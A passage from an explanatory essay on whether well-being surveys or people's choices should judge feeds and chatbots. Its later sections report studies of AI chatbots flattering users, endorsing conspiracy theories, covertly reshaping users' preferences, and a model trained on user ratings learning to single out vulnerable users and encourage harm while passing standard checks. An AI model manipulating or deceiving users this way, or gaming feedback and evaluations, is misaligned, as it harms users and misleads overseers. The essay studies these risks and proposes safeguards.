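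Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice. Among people who expected to be equally happy with either option, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status mattered most. People also gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This may be another reason a month without Facebook seemed to be worth $2,600. If people value income more than its effect on their happiness implies, converting happiness into income will produce figures higher than what they would pay.

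An analyst who always gave people what they expected to make them happiest would overrule them about one time in six, and most often in scenarios that resembled the students' own major decisions. But the choices were hypothetical, and a student who says she would take the practical career may follow her interests when the time comes. Some people may also have adjusted one answer to match the other, in which case the 83 percent agreement between choices and expected happiness is too high.

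Benjamin and the same co-authors addressed the first problem in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the study of medical students' hospital rankings that UCLA Anderson Review describes. They surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after the students submitted their rankings to the national system that assigns them to hospitals. These choices were real, and the system gave students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers asked about each student's top four programmes, including how prestigious and stressful each one was and how happy and satisfied the student expected to be there.

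Students gave more weight to prestige and their partner's wishes, and less to their social life, in their rankings than in their predictions of well-being. Their predictions of life satisfaction matched the weights in their rankings more closely than their predictions of happiness did. So did their answers to a question that asks people to place their life on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. An index that combined several measures matched the rankings no better overall than one of these questions alone.

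An analyst who asks about life satisfaction will overrule people less than one who asks about happiness, probably because people can be more satisfied with their lives because of a prestigious job even if it doesn't make them happier. Even so, life satisfaction and choice did not match. Benjamin and his co-authors think well-being data are inadequate for measuring exactly how much of one thing people would trade for another, but may sometimes show which of two options people prefer.

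### When people can't choose what would satisfy them

Research on working hours suggests that some conflicts between well-being and choice have a more ordinary cause. In *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, Akay, Bargain and Jara (2017) used a long-running survey of British households to compare the preferences for income and leisure implied by people's working hours with those implied by their reported well-being. The two sets of preferences were very similar on average, but they differed for some groups, such as people with health problems.

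The published version, *Experienced versus decision utility* (2023), estimated how many hours each person would work to maximize their well-being and compared that with how many they worked. About three-quarters of people made decisions that were "not inconsistent" with maximizing their well-being. This is weaker than showing that they did maximize it, because imprecise estimates make inconsistency harder to detect. Among the rest, constraints such as a rigid labour market explained more than half of the gap.

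Suppose a man works 45 hours a week, and the estimates imply that he would be most satisfied with 35. If his employer offers only full-time jobs, an economist who says he would be better off working less does not overrule him. He may have been saying the same thing for years. Inferring from his 45 hours that he prefers them would misrepresent him.

A product trap constrains people's leisure use of a feed much as an employer's demands would. A student who stays on TikTok only because her friends are there has never been able to choose a campus without it. If she says TikTok makes her unhappy, her answer may be a better guide than her daily use to what she would choose for everyone.

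### Objections from philosophy

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, is the best-known argument that people want more than good feelings. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank believing it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. If he was right, an analyst who judges by feelings alone would have to say that people who refuse are making themselves worse off.

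One reply to Nozick is that people may prefer the life they know. If you learned that you had been in the experience machine all along, you might well hesitate to leave your friends there for an unknown reality. Your reluctance to enter the machine may therefore not show that you value reality for its own sake. Measuring well-being by life satisfaction instead of feelings does not answer Nozick's objection, however, since a woman in the machine who believed she had written a great novel would presumably rate her life highly.

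Benjamin and colleagues point out that philosophers' examples of this kind involve extreme situations and a broader idea of happiness than surveys measure. But the students who would take a practical career over a more enjoyable one illustrate much the same point as Nozick's tank example, and they were considering an ordinary choice.

Medical patients provide real examples. Loewenstein and Ubel report that people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, have moods similar to those of other people. When researchers asked these patients to imagine that they had ten years left to live, the median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowel function. The patients knew from experience what a colostomy is like. In another study, after an exercise reminded people how emotions fade over time, they expected life with a disability to be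 better than they had before, but they would still have sacrificed just as much to avoid it.

Bernheim suspects that colostomy patients rate their happiness against a new idea of what is normal. Loewenstein and Ubel tested for this by asking people with diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. These patients used the scale in the same way as healthy people. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the patients really have adapted, and that people care about what they can do and what their lives mean even when neither affects their mood. An official who counted only mood would see little reason to spend money on preventing colostomies.

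Kahneman requires a separate value judgement before anyone uses experienced utility, which offers some protection against paternalism. *Back to Kahneman* suggests that one such judgement should be whether the ratings capture everything relevant, which they clearly don't for a colostomy or a career. But someone has to decide what is relevant, and an analyst who decides this for another person is being paternalistic about ends.

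The philosopher Daniel Hausman does not think that welfare consists of satisfied preferences or pleasant feelings. People can prefer things out of ignorance or for someone else's sake, so getting what they prefer need not make them better off. He accepts preferences as evidence of welfare when people are well informed, are thinking of their own interests and are good judges of them. If he is right, economists cannot escape the charge of paternalism by saying that they merely take people's word, because they still rely on a theory about what people's choices or moods are evidence of.

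Bernheim's view is roughly that economists can't wait for philosophers to agree on what welfare is, but he has a further objection to happiness surveys. At a given moment, he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased about some success at work, enjoying a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite. He does not think these add up to an overall feeling that he could report in a survey. He forms an overall judgement only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weight he gives to the mosquito bite may depend on which he is doing.

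This would mean that a survey answer is no closer to a person's true welfare than a choice is. Bernheim prefers choices because when Norma chooses, she weighs up her experiences to pick what is best for her, and a policymaker choosing on her behalf wants to know what that is. When she answers a survey, she is trying to answer a question, and her answer depends on how she interprets it. At a party, she may say that wine would make her happier than soda but still choose soda because she has to drive home. A broader question could get her to consider the drive, but the analyst would still not know whether she gave it the same weight as she would when choosing a drink.

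The argument about purpose is persuasive for deliberate choices, such as those of the medical students, but much less so for someone who opens an app 40 times a day out of habit. She isn't weighing up her life each time, so we have no more reason to treat her scrolling as her overall judgement than to treat a survey answer that way. By Bernheim's own reasoning, we should give more weight to the choices she makes when she stops to think, such as whether to install a blocker.

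The legal scholar Matthew Adler also favours preferences over happiness surveys, provided that the preferences are well informed. Happiness surveys measure how people feel or how they think their lives are going, but not how much of that they would give up for something else. Adler would instead have people choose between possible lives that differ in health, income, happiness and so on. Happiness would then count for as much as each person thinks it should. But people don't have to live with these choices, and few can reliably imagine a life very unlike their own.

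### Two readers of political news

Suppose two women read political news in their feeds every evening and feel anxious afterwards. The first knows the news makes her anxious but wants it anyway, because she thinks a citizen should know what her government is doing. The second wishes she could stop reading it.

An analyst who judges by choice will agree with the first woman, because she has misunderstood nothing and he has no error to correct. An analyst who judges by mood will say the news is bad for her. This is paternalism about ends, since she already knows about the anxiety and has decided it is worth it. If he asks about life satisfaction instead, he may avoid contradicting her, because she can give her life a high score for living up to her principles. But nothing guarantees that she will give those principles the same weight in a survey as she does when she picks up her phone.

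However, she has said only that she wants the news, not that she wants a ranking algorithm to pick the angriest version of it. If researchers found that a different feed kept her equally well informed and made her less anxious, they would be telling her about a better way to get what she already wants. Using well-being data is least paternalistic when both options being compared give people the other things they care about.

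The second woman poses more of a problem for the choice-based standard. An analyst who treats each evening she spends reading as evidence that the reading benefits her ignores what she says she wants, and he relies on behaviour that the feed was built to produce. Bernheim discusses a similar case, in which Norma drinks wine and says, "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much!" He argues that if she means it, she would choose soda when able to commit herself in advance. Her wish is then evidence about another choice, which conflicts with her choice of wine. But his criterion does not settle such conflicts, as when the feed user wanted a block at noon and her feed at nine. It therefore does not settle the second woman's case, even though she has told the analyst which option she prefers.

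An analyst who judges by mood will agree with her, but because the news makes her anxious, not because she wants to stop. If the news put her in a good mood and she wanted to stop because it was making her despise her neighbours, he would tell her that the feed was good for her, overruling her as he overruled the first woman.

| How the analyst judges | The woman who wants the news despite her anxiety | The woman who wishes she could stop |
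|---|---|---|
| By what she does each evening | He agrees with her | He overrules her wish |
| By her choices, corrected for errors | He agrees with her | He reaches no verdict, unless he finds an error or treats her evening choices as weakness of will |
| By her mood | He overrules her about ends | He agrees with her only if the news lowers her mood |
| By her life satisfaction | He overrules her if her score gives being informed too little weight | He agrees with her only if the news lowers her satisfaction |

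The well-being standard is therefore less paternalistic in one respect and more paternalistic in another. An analyst who relies on well-being reports doesn't have to declare anyone's choices mistaken, and he can support people who are unhappy with their own habits. But he is more likely than one who relies on choices to overrule people who have knowingly put something else ahead of feeling good. He can't tell the two women apart by their moods, which may be identical. He would have to ask them something like the question Benjamin and colleagues added for some of their respondents, "which would you want yourself to choose?"

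### Asking people which measure should count

Perhaps researchers could avoid imposing a goal on people by asking them how much their happiness should count. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,008 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two equally long lives, one with high well-being and poor physical health and the other with low well-being and excellent health. About half of the choices were for the life with high well-being. An earlier survey asked 13,000 people to choose between well-being and other goods, including health. Depending on how the question described well-being, 71 to 82 percent of the British respondents preferred it to a better career and 57 to 67 percent preferred it to a higher income, but only 29 to 43 percent preferred it to health.

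These answers suggest that most people think their happiness matters a great deal, but few think it is all that matters. They don't justify judging everyone by happiness. A regulator who did so because most people rank happiness above their careers would still impose that standard on the 18 to 29 percent who don't. The regulator could avoid this by using each person's own answer to decide how to judge their case, which would be possible for an app's settings but not for a law.

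The answers also depend on who is answering. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. Adler and colleagues told a random half of their sample that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This made people more likely to choose the happy life, but their own health affected the choice much more. People were also somewhat more willing to choose happiness over health for a friend than for themselves, and when the question described feeling "happy" rather than "satisfied". A regulator could therefore use the wording of the question to move the results toward a preferred answer.

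Replacing choices with reports can still leave a well-being standard dependent on preferences. When a woman says that her mood should count for more than being well informed, she is stating a preference. If her mood counts because she says so, her preferences ultimately determine what counts, as Adler thinks they should. If the feed can shape her choices, it may also shape what she says should count.

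### Using reports to inform choices

Loewenstein and Ubel propose combining the two standards by letting people decide after telling them what researchers know about how each option feels to those who live with it. They reject judging by choice alone because people make too many mistakes, and they call giving people whatever researchers find makes them happy "strongly paternalistic". Under their proposal, a patient choosing a treatment would learn what other patients' moods were like after each one, but could still care more about something else. Bernheim accepts a similar role for well-being reports, as evidence of what people would choose if properly informed.

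This would suit the feed user at the start of the section. From her year of coin tosses, she learns something about the means to her ends that she could not have learned from scrolling, and she can decide what to do about it. It would also suit the woman who wants to follow politics, who might accept a calmer feed if someone showed her that it covered the same news.

Informing people is harder than it sounds. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 percent of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20 percent died. With the second, 16 percent died and 4 percent survived with a complication, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90 percent said they would rather have any of these complications than die, yet most chose the first operation. Repeated attempts to talk people out of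 this choice had little success. Loewenstein and Ubel also admit that researchers who try to correct a choice must already believe it is wrong. Their proposal is therefore still paternalistic about means, but it does so openly, which lets the patient argue back.

The woman who wishes she could stop already has the information she needs. A time limit that she sets herself would help her more than further information, and most participants in the 2020 phone experiment used one when it was offered. The company that offered the limit would not be overruling her, because she would be restricting herself.

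Neither information nor a time limit would free a student from a product trap, because she can't make her friends leave with her. For decisions that individuals can't make alone, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that a random sample of the people affected hear experts explain what is known about how each option feels, then have time to deliberate and propose a policy. A university could do this before deciding whether to discourage TikTok on campus. Students who lost the vote could still fairly say that others had restricted them, but it would be students who had heard the evidence who judged what matters.

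## Can influence distort the reports it is judged by?

Anyone who uses well-being reports to check choices that a feed has shaped assumes that the feed has not also shaped the reports. An operator who keeps any change to the feed that increases use may unintentionally change survey answers too, by altering what users compare their lives with. If a company trains its system on the answers, it will keep whatever raises them, including changes that do nothing to improve users' lives.

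### Feeling better or rating differently

Suppose a woman moves next to a railway, and her rating of her nights falls to 4 out of 10 and then climbs back to 7. She may have stopped noticing the trains, which is adaptation, a real recovery in how she feels. Or the trains may wake her as often as ever, but she now compares her nights with the dreadful first month. This is response shift, a change in the standard she uses to rate her life. The 7 is a good measure of her experience if she has adapted, but it overstates how well she is sleeping if her standard has shifted.

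Loewenstein and Ubel report evidence that people both interpret the scale differently and adapt to their circumstances. Older people understand "perfect health" differently from young people, and so report less decline in their own health than they otherwise would. But when researchers had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood at random moments for a week, the two groups differed only slightly. People can report their current mood without comparing their life with much else, so this looks like adaptation. Patients also did not seem to be pretending to be happier than they were. People with Parkinson's disease reported about the same life satisfaction whether the caller mentioned their clinic or only a university study.

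A chatbot may also be able to change the standard people use to judge their social lives. In the sycophancy trial, the flattering assistant left people less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral one did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this difference was related more to how close the assistant came to other people in making participants feel understood than to how understanding it seemed on its own. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering assistant did not make them blame others more for a conflict, so a lower opinion of friends is a less likely explanation. The results are consistent with a raised standard but don't prove one, because the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt.

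A raised standard is a harm mainly when it makes the experience itself worse. Suppose a woman rates her friends lower after getting used to a chatbot. She has lost very little if she still enjoys dinner with them as much as before, but the loss is real if she spends the meal wishing that they listened like the chatbot. A higher standard can also be worth having. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a wine connoisseur who gets less pleasure from a typical glass than a novice does, and they suspect that few connoisseurs would want their old taste back.

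A randomized trial does not remove this kind of distortion, because a shift that the chatbot causes occurs only among its users. For them,

change in reported score = change in well-being + change due to the new standard

and the trial measures only the sum. Researchers could look for the second part by asking both groups to rate the same imaginary friendships at the end, much as Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients to rate dandruff and quadriplegia. If chatbot users gave the same imaginary friend a lower score than the other group did, their standard would probably have moved.

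### Learning to be content with little

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived in poverty or under someone else's control may be content because they have learned to expect little. Few of us would conclude that nothing is wrong with their lives. Improving the scale would not solve this problem, because their contentment may be real, and life-satisfaction questions and moment-by-moment ratings would then both record it accurately.

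Something similar could happen to a man whose only regular company is a companion app. In the first month he misses having friends. Two years later he has stopped wanting them, and he rates his life 8 out of 10. His survey answers would show no problem. He might even seem to have benefited if researchers compared him with lonely men randomly assigned to go without the app, who still missed having friends and were looking for them.

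The philosopher Wayne Sumner held that a person's life goes well if she finds it satisfying, but only if her satisfaction is authentic. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) identifies two conditions for authenticity. First, her satisfaction must not depend on false beliefs about the parts of her life that matter to her. She knows enough when more information would not change her assessment. Second, her satisfaction must be autonomous, which rules out satisfaction that results from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner thought that people like Sen's "hopeless beggar" and "dominated housewife" fail the second condition because they never had the chance to form their own values.

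Under the first condition, a businessman's satisfaction does not count as welfare while he is deceived. He thinks he has everything he wanted, but his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him only so that they can borrow the car, and his partner is embezzling from the firm. If he found out, Sumner would let him decide how his life had gone. He might call it a farce or say it was great anyway.

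### How much simplicity survives

The well-being standard was appealing because an analyst could take people's word for how they were doing. Under Sumner's conditions, the analyst also needs to know what those people believe and where their standards came from.

He can test for false beliefs to some extent. He could tell a random half of a companion app's users how the company tunes the app to keep them talking. If they remain as satisfied as the other half, their satisfaction did not depend on not knowing this. But he has to choose which facts to tell them, which is much like deciding which choices were mistakes.

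Autonomy is harder, and Petersen notes that Sumner never fully worked out what it requires. Sumner's default was to trust people's assessments of their lives unless there is evidence that they are uninformed or not autonomous. That keeps the standard simple for most purposes, but if someone has spent hours a day for years with a system designed to hold her attention, the analyst already has some reason to doubt her assessment.

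The analyst also cannot reject every standard that somebody else helped to form. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools and public-health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and that societies generally regard this as legitimate. The analyst therefore needs a view about which influences are acceptable before he can use people's reports to judge an influence. This is close to the circularity that made choices suspect. He can avoid part of it, because he can establish that a company lied to its users without deciding what is good for them.

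Sumner's conditions also have odd consequences. Petersen imagines a stranger who points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. Since your terror depended on the false belief that the gun was real, Sumner's theory implies that we cannot say those seconds were bad for you, at least until you learn the truth and make up your mind. Petersen also asks which assessment counts if an informed person keeps changing her mind. A man might regret his year with a companion app when he is 40 and be grateful for it when he is 50, knowing the same facts both times. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that the conditions lead Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism, the view that how well a life goes depends on the attitudes of the person living it.

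One solution is to give uninformed happiness less weight instead of none. Then the terror counts, and so does some of the businessman's contentment, but someone has to decide how much of it to count.

The standard stays fairly simple when both groups in a trial know the same facts and the trial is too short to change what they want from life. A four-week comparison of two feed rankings may meet both conditions. Using a companion chatbot for several years does not, and a distorted report would matter most in that case.

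### Honest bad news and pleasant flattery

Even if nobody's standards change, a person's reports can move in the opposite direction from her welfare.

| | Reports rise | Reports fall |
|---|---|---|
| The influence helps | A chatbot encourages a lonely student to join a choir, and she makes friends | A chatbot tells a man that the mole on his arm could be cancerous, and he worries until a surgeon removes it |
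| The influence harms | A chatbot praises a man's hopeless business plan, and he cheerfully invests his savings | A feed keeps a student scrolling until two in the morning, and she is tired and irritable all week |

A survey that week would be right about the choir and the late nights and wrong about the other two. A later survey would probably correct both errors, since the first man recovers and the second runs out of money. So someone who thinks only feelings matter can say the survey came too early.

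That answer doesn't work in every case. Suppose a widow asks a chatbot to help her sort through old letters, and it points out that her husband had a second family. She may be sadder for the rest of her life and still be glad she knows. If we judge by her mood, we will conclude that the chatbot harmed her, however late we survey her.

These cases also show that a fall in reported well-being is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The man with the mole felt worse after hearing the truth, but he wasn't manipulated, because he was free to act on it. A chatbot that praises a bad plan to keep its user talking manipulates him by exploiting his wish for approval, even though he feels better for it.

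Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found something like this in users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They took more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and had an AI model pick out those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these a thumbs up more often than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, approval was again above average. When they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote for them, approval was well below average. Many of those users said they regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". People apparently rated the chatbot lower for harm they noticed, while those misled without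 realizing it were pleased.

A thumbs up for a conversation is a much narrower report than a life-satisfaction score, and few users give one. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe risks are also uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, risk to users' beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

### Training a system on the reports

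In those conversations, the pleasing reports may have been a side effect. The danger grows if a developer trains a system to raise people's reports. Suppose that

score = true well-being + distortable part

where the distortable part is anything that changes people's answers without improving their lives, such as flattery just before the survey. A developer tests two policies for how a chatbot should behave, with these invented effects in standard deviations (SDs):

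| | True well-being | Distortable part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Policy B | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.25 |

Policy B scores higher, 0.25 to 0.10, although it leaves users worse off. A large randomized trial would not fix this, because it would correctly show that B raises the score more.

Now suppose that the developer tries thousands of policies, whose effects on the two parts are unrelated and follow bell curves centred on zero. Let the SD of the effects be w for true well-being and d for the distortable part. On average, the share of a policy's score that reflects a real improvement is

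w² ÷ (w² + d²)

If the distortable part has twice the standard deviation of true well-being, the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or a fifth. A policy that scores 0.25 then improves well-being by only 0.05 on average. This gain can become a loss if the policies that distort answers the most also tend to do the most damage. With the same standard deviations, higher scores predict lower well-being once the correlation between the two parts falls below −0.5.

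Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law. When people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes research on when this does harm. Optimizing hard for a measure remains useful if huge improvements in the true goal are more common than huge errors in the measure. As huge errors become relatively more common, optimizing harder becomes useless and then harmful. This is worrying for chatbots because they can probably improve someone's life only to a limited extent but might change her survey answers a great deal.

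Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, saw a small language model learn to exploit such errors when they trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and a few of them gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their personality. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than before training.

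The researchers made the simulated users vulnerable, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. But it suggests that an average well-being score would be a poor way to detect harm to them. If a chatbot lowered the well-being of 2 percent of its users by 1 SD, the average would fall by 0.02 SD. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

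The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current methods of training on human feedback may also reward manipulation. However, developers do not train on raw user ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over users' judgement. They had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. Its choices were about the same in this respect as the chatbot's ordinary replies, so the preference model neither shared nor corrected the bias in users' ratings.

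### Changing the person who gives the score

A system can also raise its score by changing what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who would rate a day of conspiracy theories at −100. After the first day, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further day at +100. If a day without them counts as zero, five days of conspiracy theories add up to −100 + 400 = 300. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him if the sum covers more than two days.

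This scoring method is close to experienced utility because it adds up how Bob feels at each moment. If the developer used Bob's original preferences instead, the system would leave him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would feed him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it often favoured doing nothing.

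We cannot tell from the ratings alone which changes are wrong. Someone who hates opera until she has heard enough of it, and loves it from then on, could give exactly the same ratings as Bob. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether what changed their minds was true, and whether they could have resisted it.

Kanwal and Tran later propose monitoring and limiting how AI systems change people's preferences, instead of only trying to satisfy those preferences. They want the changes to stay within bounds and to be ones that people endorse on reflection. This would rule out much covert steering, but a system may also influence how people reflect. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more. She ends up content with her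 diet and endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

### Making the reports harder to distort

The simplest safeguard is to wait before asking people about their well-being. Suppose policy B's distortion halves every week, while its effect on true well-being lasts. After one week, its score has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, level with policy A's. After four weeks, it is about −0.03, which shows the harm. But waiting will not help if the system has permanently changed what people want. And if the developer trains on the delayed reports, training will favour distortions that last.

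Researchers can also ask people to stop using the system for a while before the final survey, so that any good mood from the last conversation fades. But people may miss the system. In the relationship-seeking trial, the chatbots that people were saddest to part with did not detectably change their emotional health. A survey on the first day without such a chatbot could make it look harmful, or as though users needed it. Several surveys over a few weeks would show whether the sadness passes.

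Outcomes measured outside the survey are harder to distort. Researchers can measure how much people sleep, how often they see friends and whether they keep up with work or study, preferably from records rather than memory. These measures can still miss harm. In the sycophancy trial, time spent with others did not change, so a researcher who looked only at social contact would have missed the drop in satisfaction. A company could also game the measures, for example with an app that nags people into get-togethers they don't enjoy. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recommends combining behavioural data with direct measures of well-being. If reports improve while sleep and friendships get worse, researchers should investigate why.

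The most important safeguard is probably to have outsiders collect the reports and to keep those reports out of training. Williams and colleagues used other AI models to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. A check gradually stops working when developers train against it, so at least one measure of well-being should be off limits to the people trying to improve the score.

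### A chatbot mode for long-term well-being

Some researchers nevertheless want developers to train on well-being, because the usual alternative is to train on what pleases users immediately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider of large language models offer at least one mode optimized for long-term well-being, which users could switch on. A user would choose whether the assistant should carry out her requests, think things through with her or challenge her. If it disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, and she could overrule it. Days or weeks later, the provider would send follow-up questions, using established measures such as life satisfaction alongside questions about regret and progress towards her goals. It would at first use the answers only to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only once researchers had validated them.

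The main technical difficulty is working out which replies deserve credit or blame for an outcome weeks later. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest and is told each time not to overthink them. No single reply is wrong, but after several weeks of them she may have put off looking honestly at the relationship.

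Such effects are hard to trace to individual replies, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 200 replies over a month contribute equally to raising someone's well-being by a total of 0.10 SD. Each reply then adds 0.0005 SD. A trial that varied only one reply would need about 63 million people in each group to detect its effect reliably, while a trial that compared the whole month's policy with an alternative would need about 1,570 per group to detect the full 0.10 SD. Delayed reports are therefore much better suited to choosing between versions of a chatbot than to grading its replies.

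Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to bridge the gap. The one that requires the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. Developers could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, or wait for the actual outcomes and compare entire conversations. The first two provide quick feedback, but only by replacing the outcome with a proxy. If the predictor wrongly treats a grateful goodbye as a sign of lasting benefit, training will produce more grateful goodbyes whether or not users benefit.

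In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) add that jobs, families and much else also affect how chatbot users feel, which makes it hard to attribute delayed outcomes to a model's behaviour. They also write that when developers of recommender systems moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. A well-being mode could end up being measured the same way, because a company can count renewed subscriptions more easily than people who no longer need its help.

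Making the mode optional partly answers the charge of paternalism. The woman who wishes she could stop reading political news might well switch it on, but the man with the hopeless business plan probably would not, because he thinks the chatbot already gives him good advice. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels would still steer people, and that follow-up surveys raise privacy concerns. They want providers to collect as little data as possible and to disclose what each mode optimizes.

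### Who uses well-being measures now

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had not adequately assessed how they could harm users. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission pointed to signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. Regulators can evidently invoke well-being without showing that anyone's survey scores fell.

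AI developers also say they care about more than use. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was less interested in time spent or clicks than in whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. But return visits, like long sessions on a feed, may also reflect habit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter users or try to increase engagement, and accepts reliance on Claude only where a person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This requirement resembles Sumner's condition and is just as hard to verify.

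Meta ran its own deactivation study with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, according to filings made public in November 2025 in a lawsuit by US school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the results, and that it internally attributed them to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively from its documents.

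Meta's internal explanation was, in effect, that demand effects had shaped the answers. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders can assess it only if they can see the study, as they can with the published Facebook experiments of 2018 and 2020.
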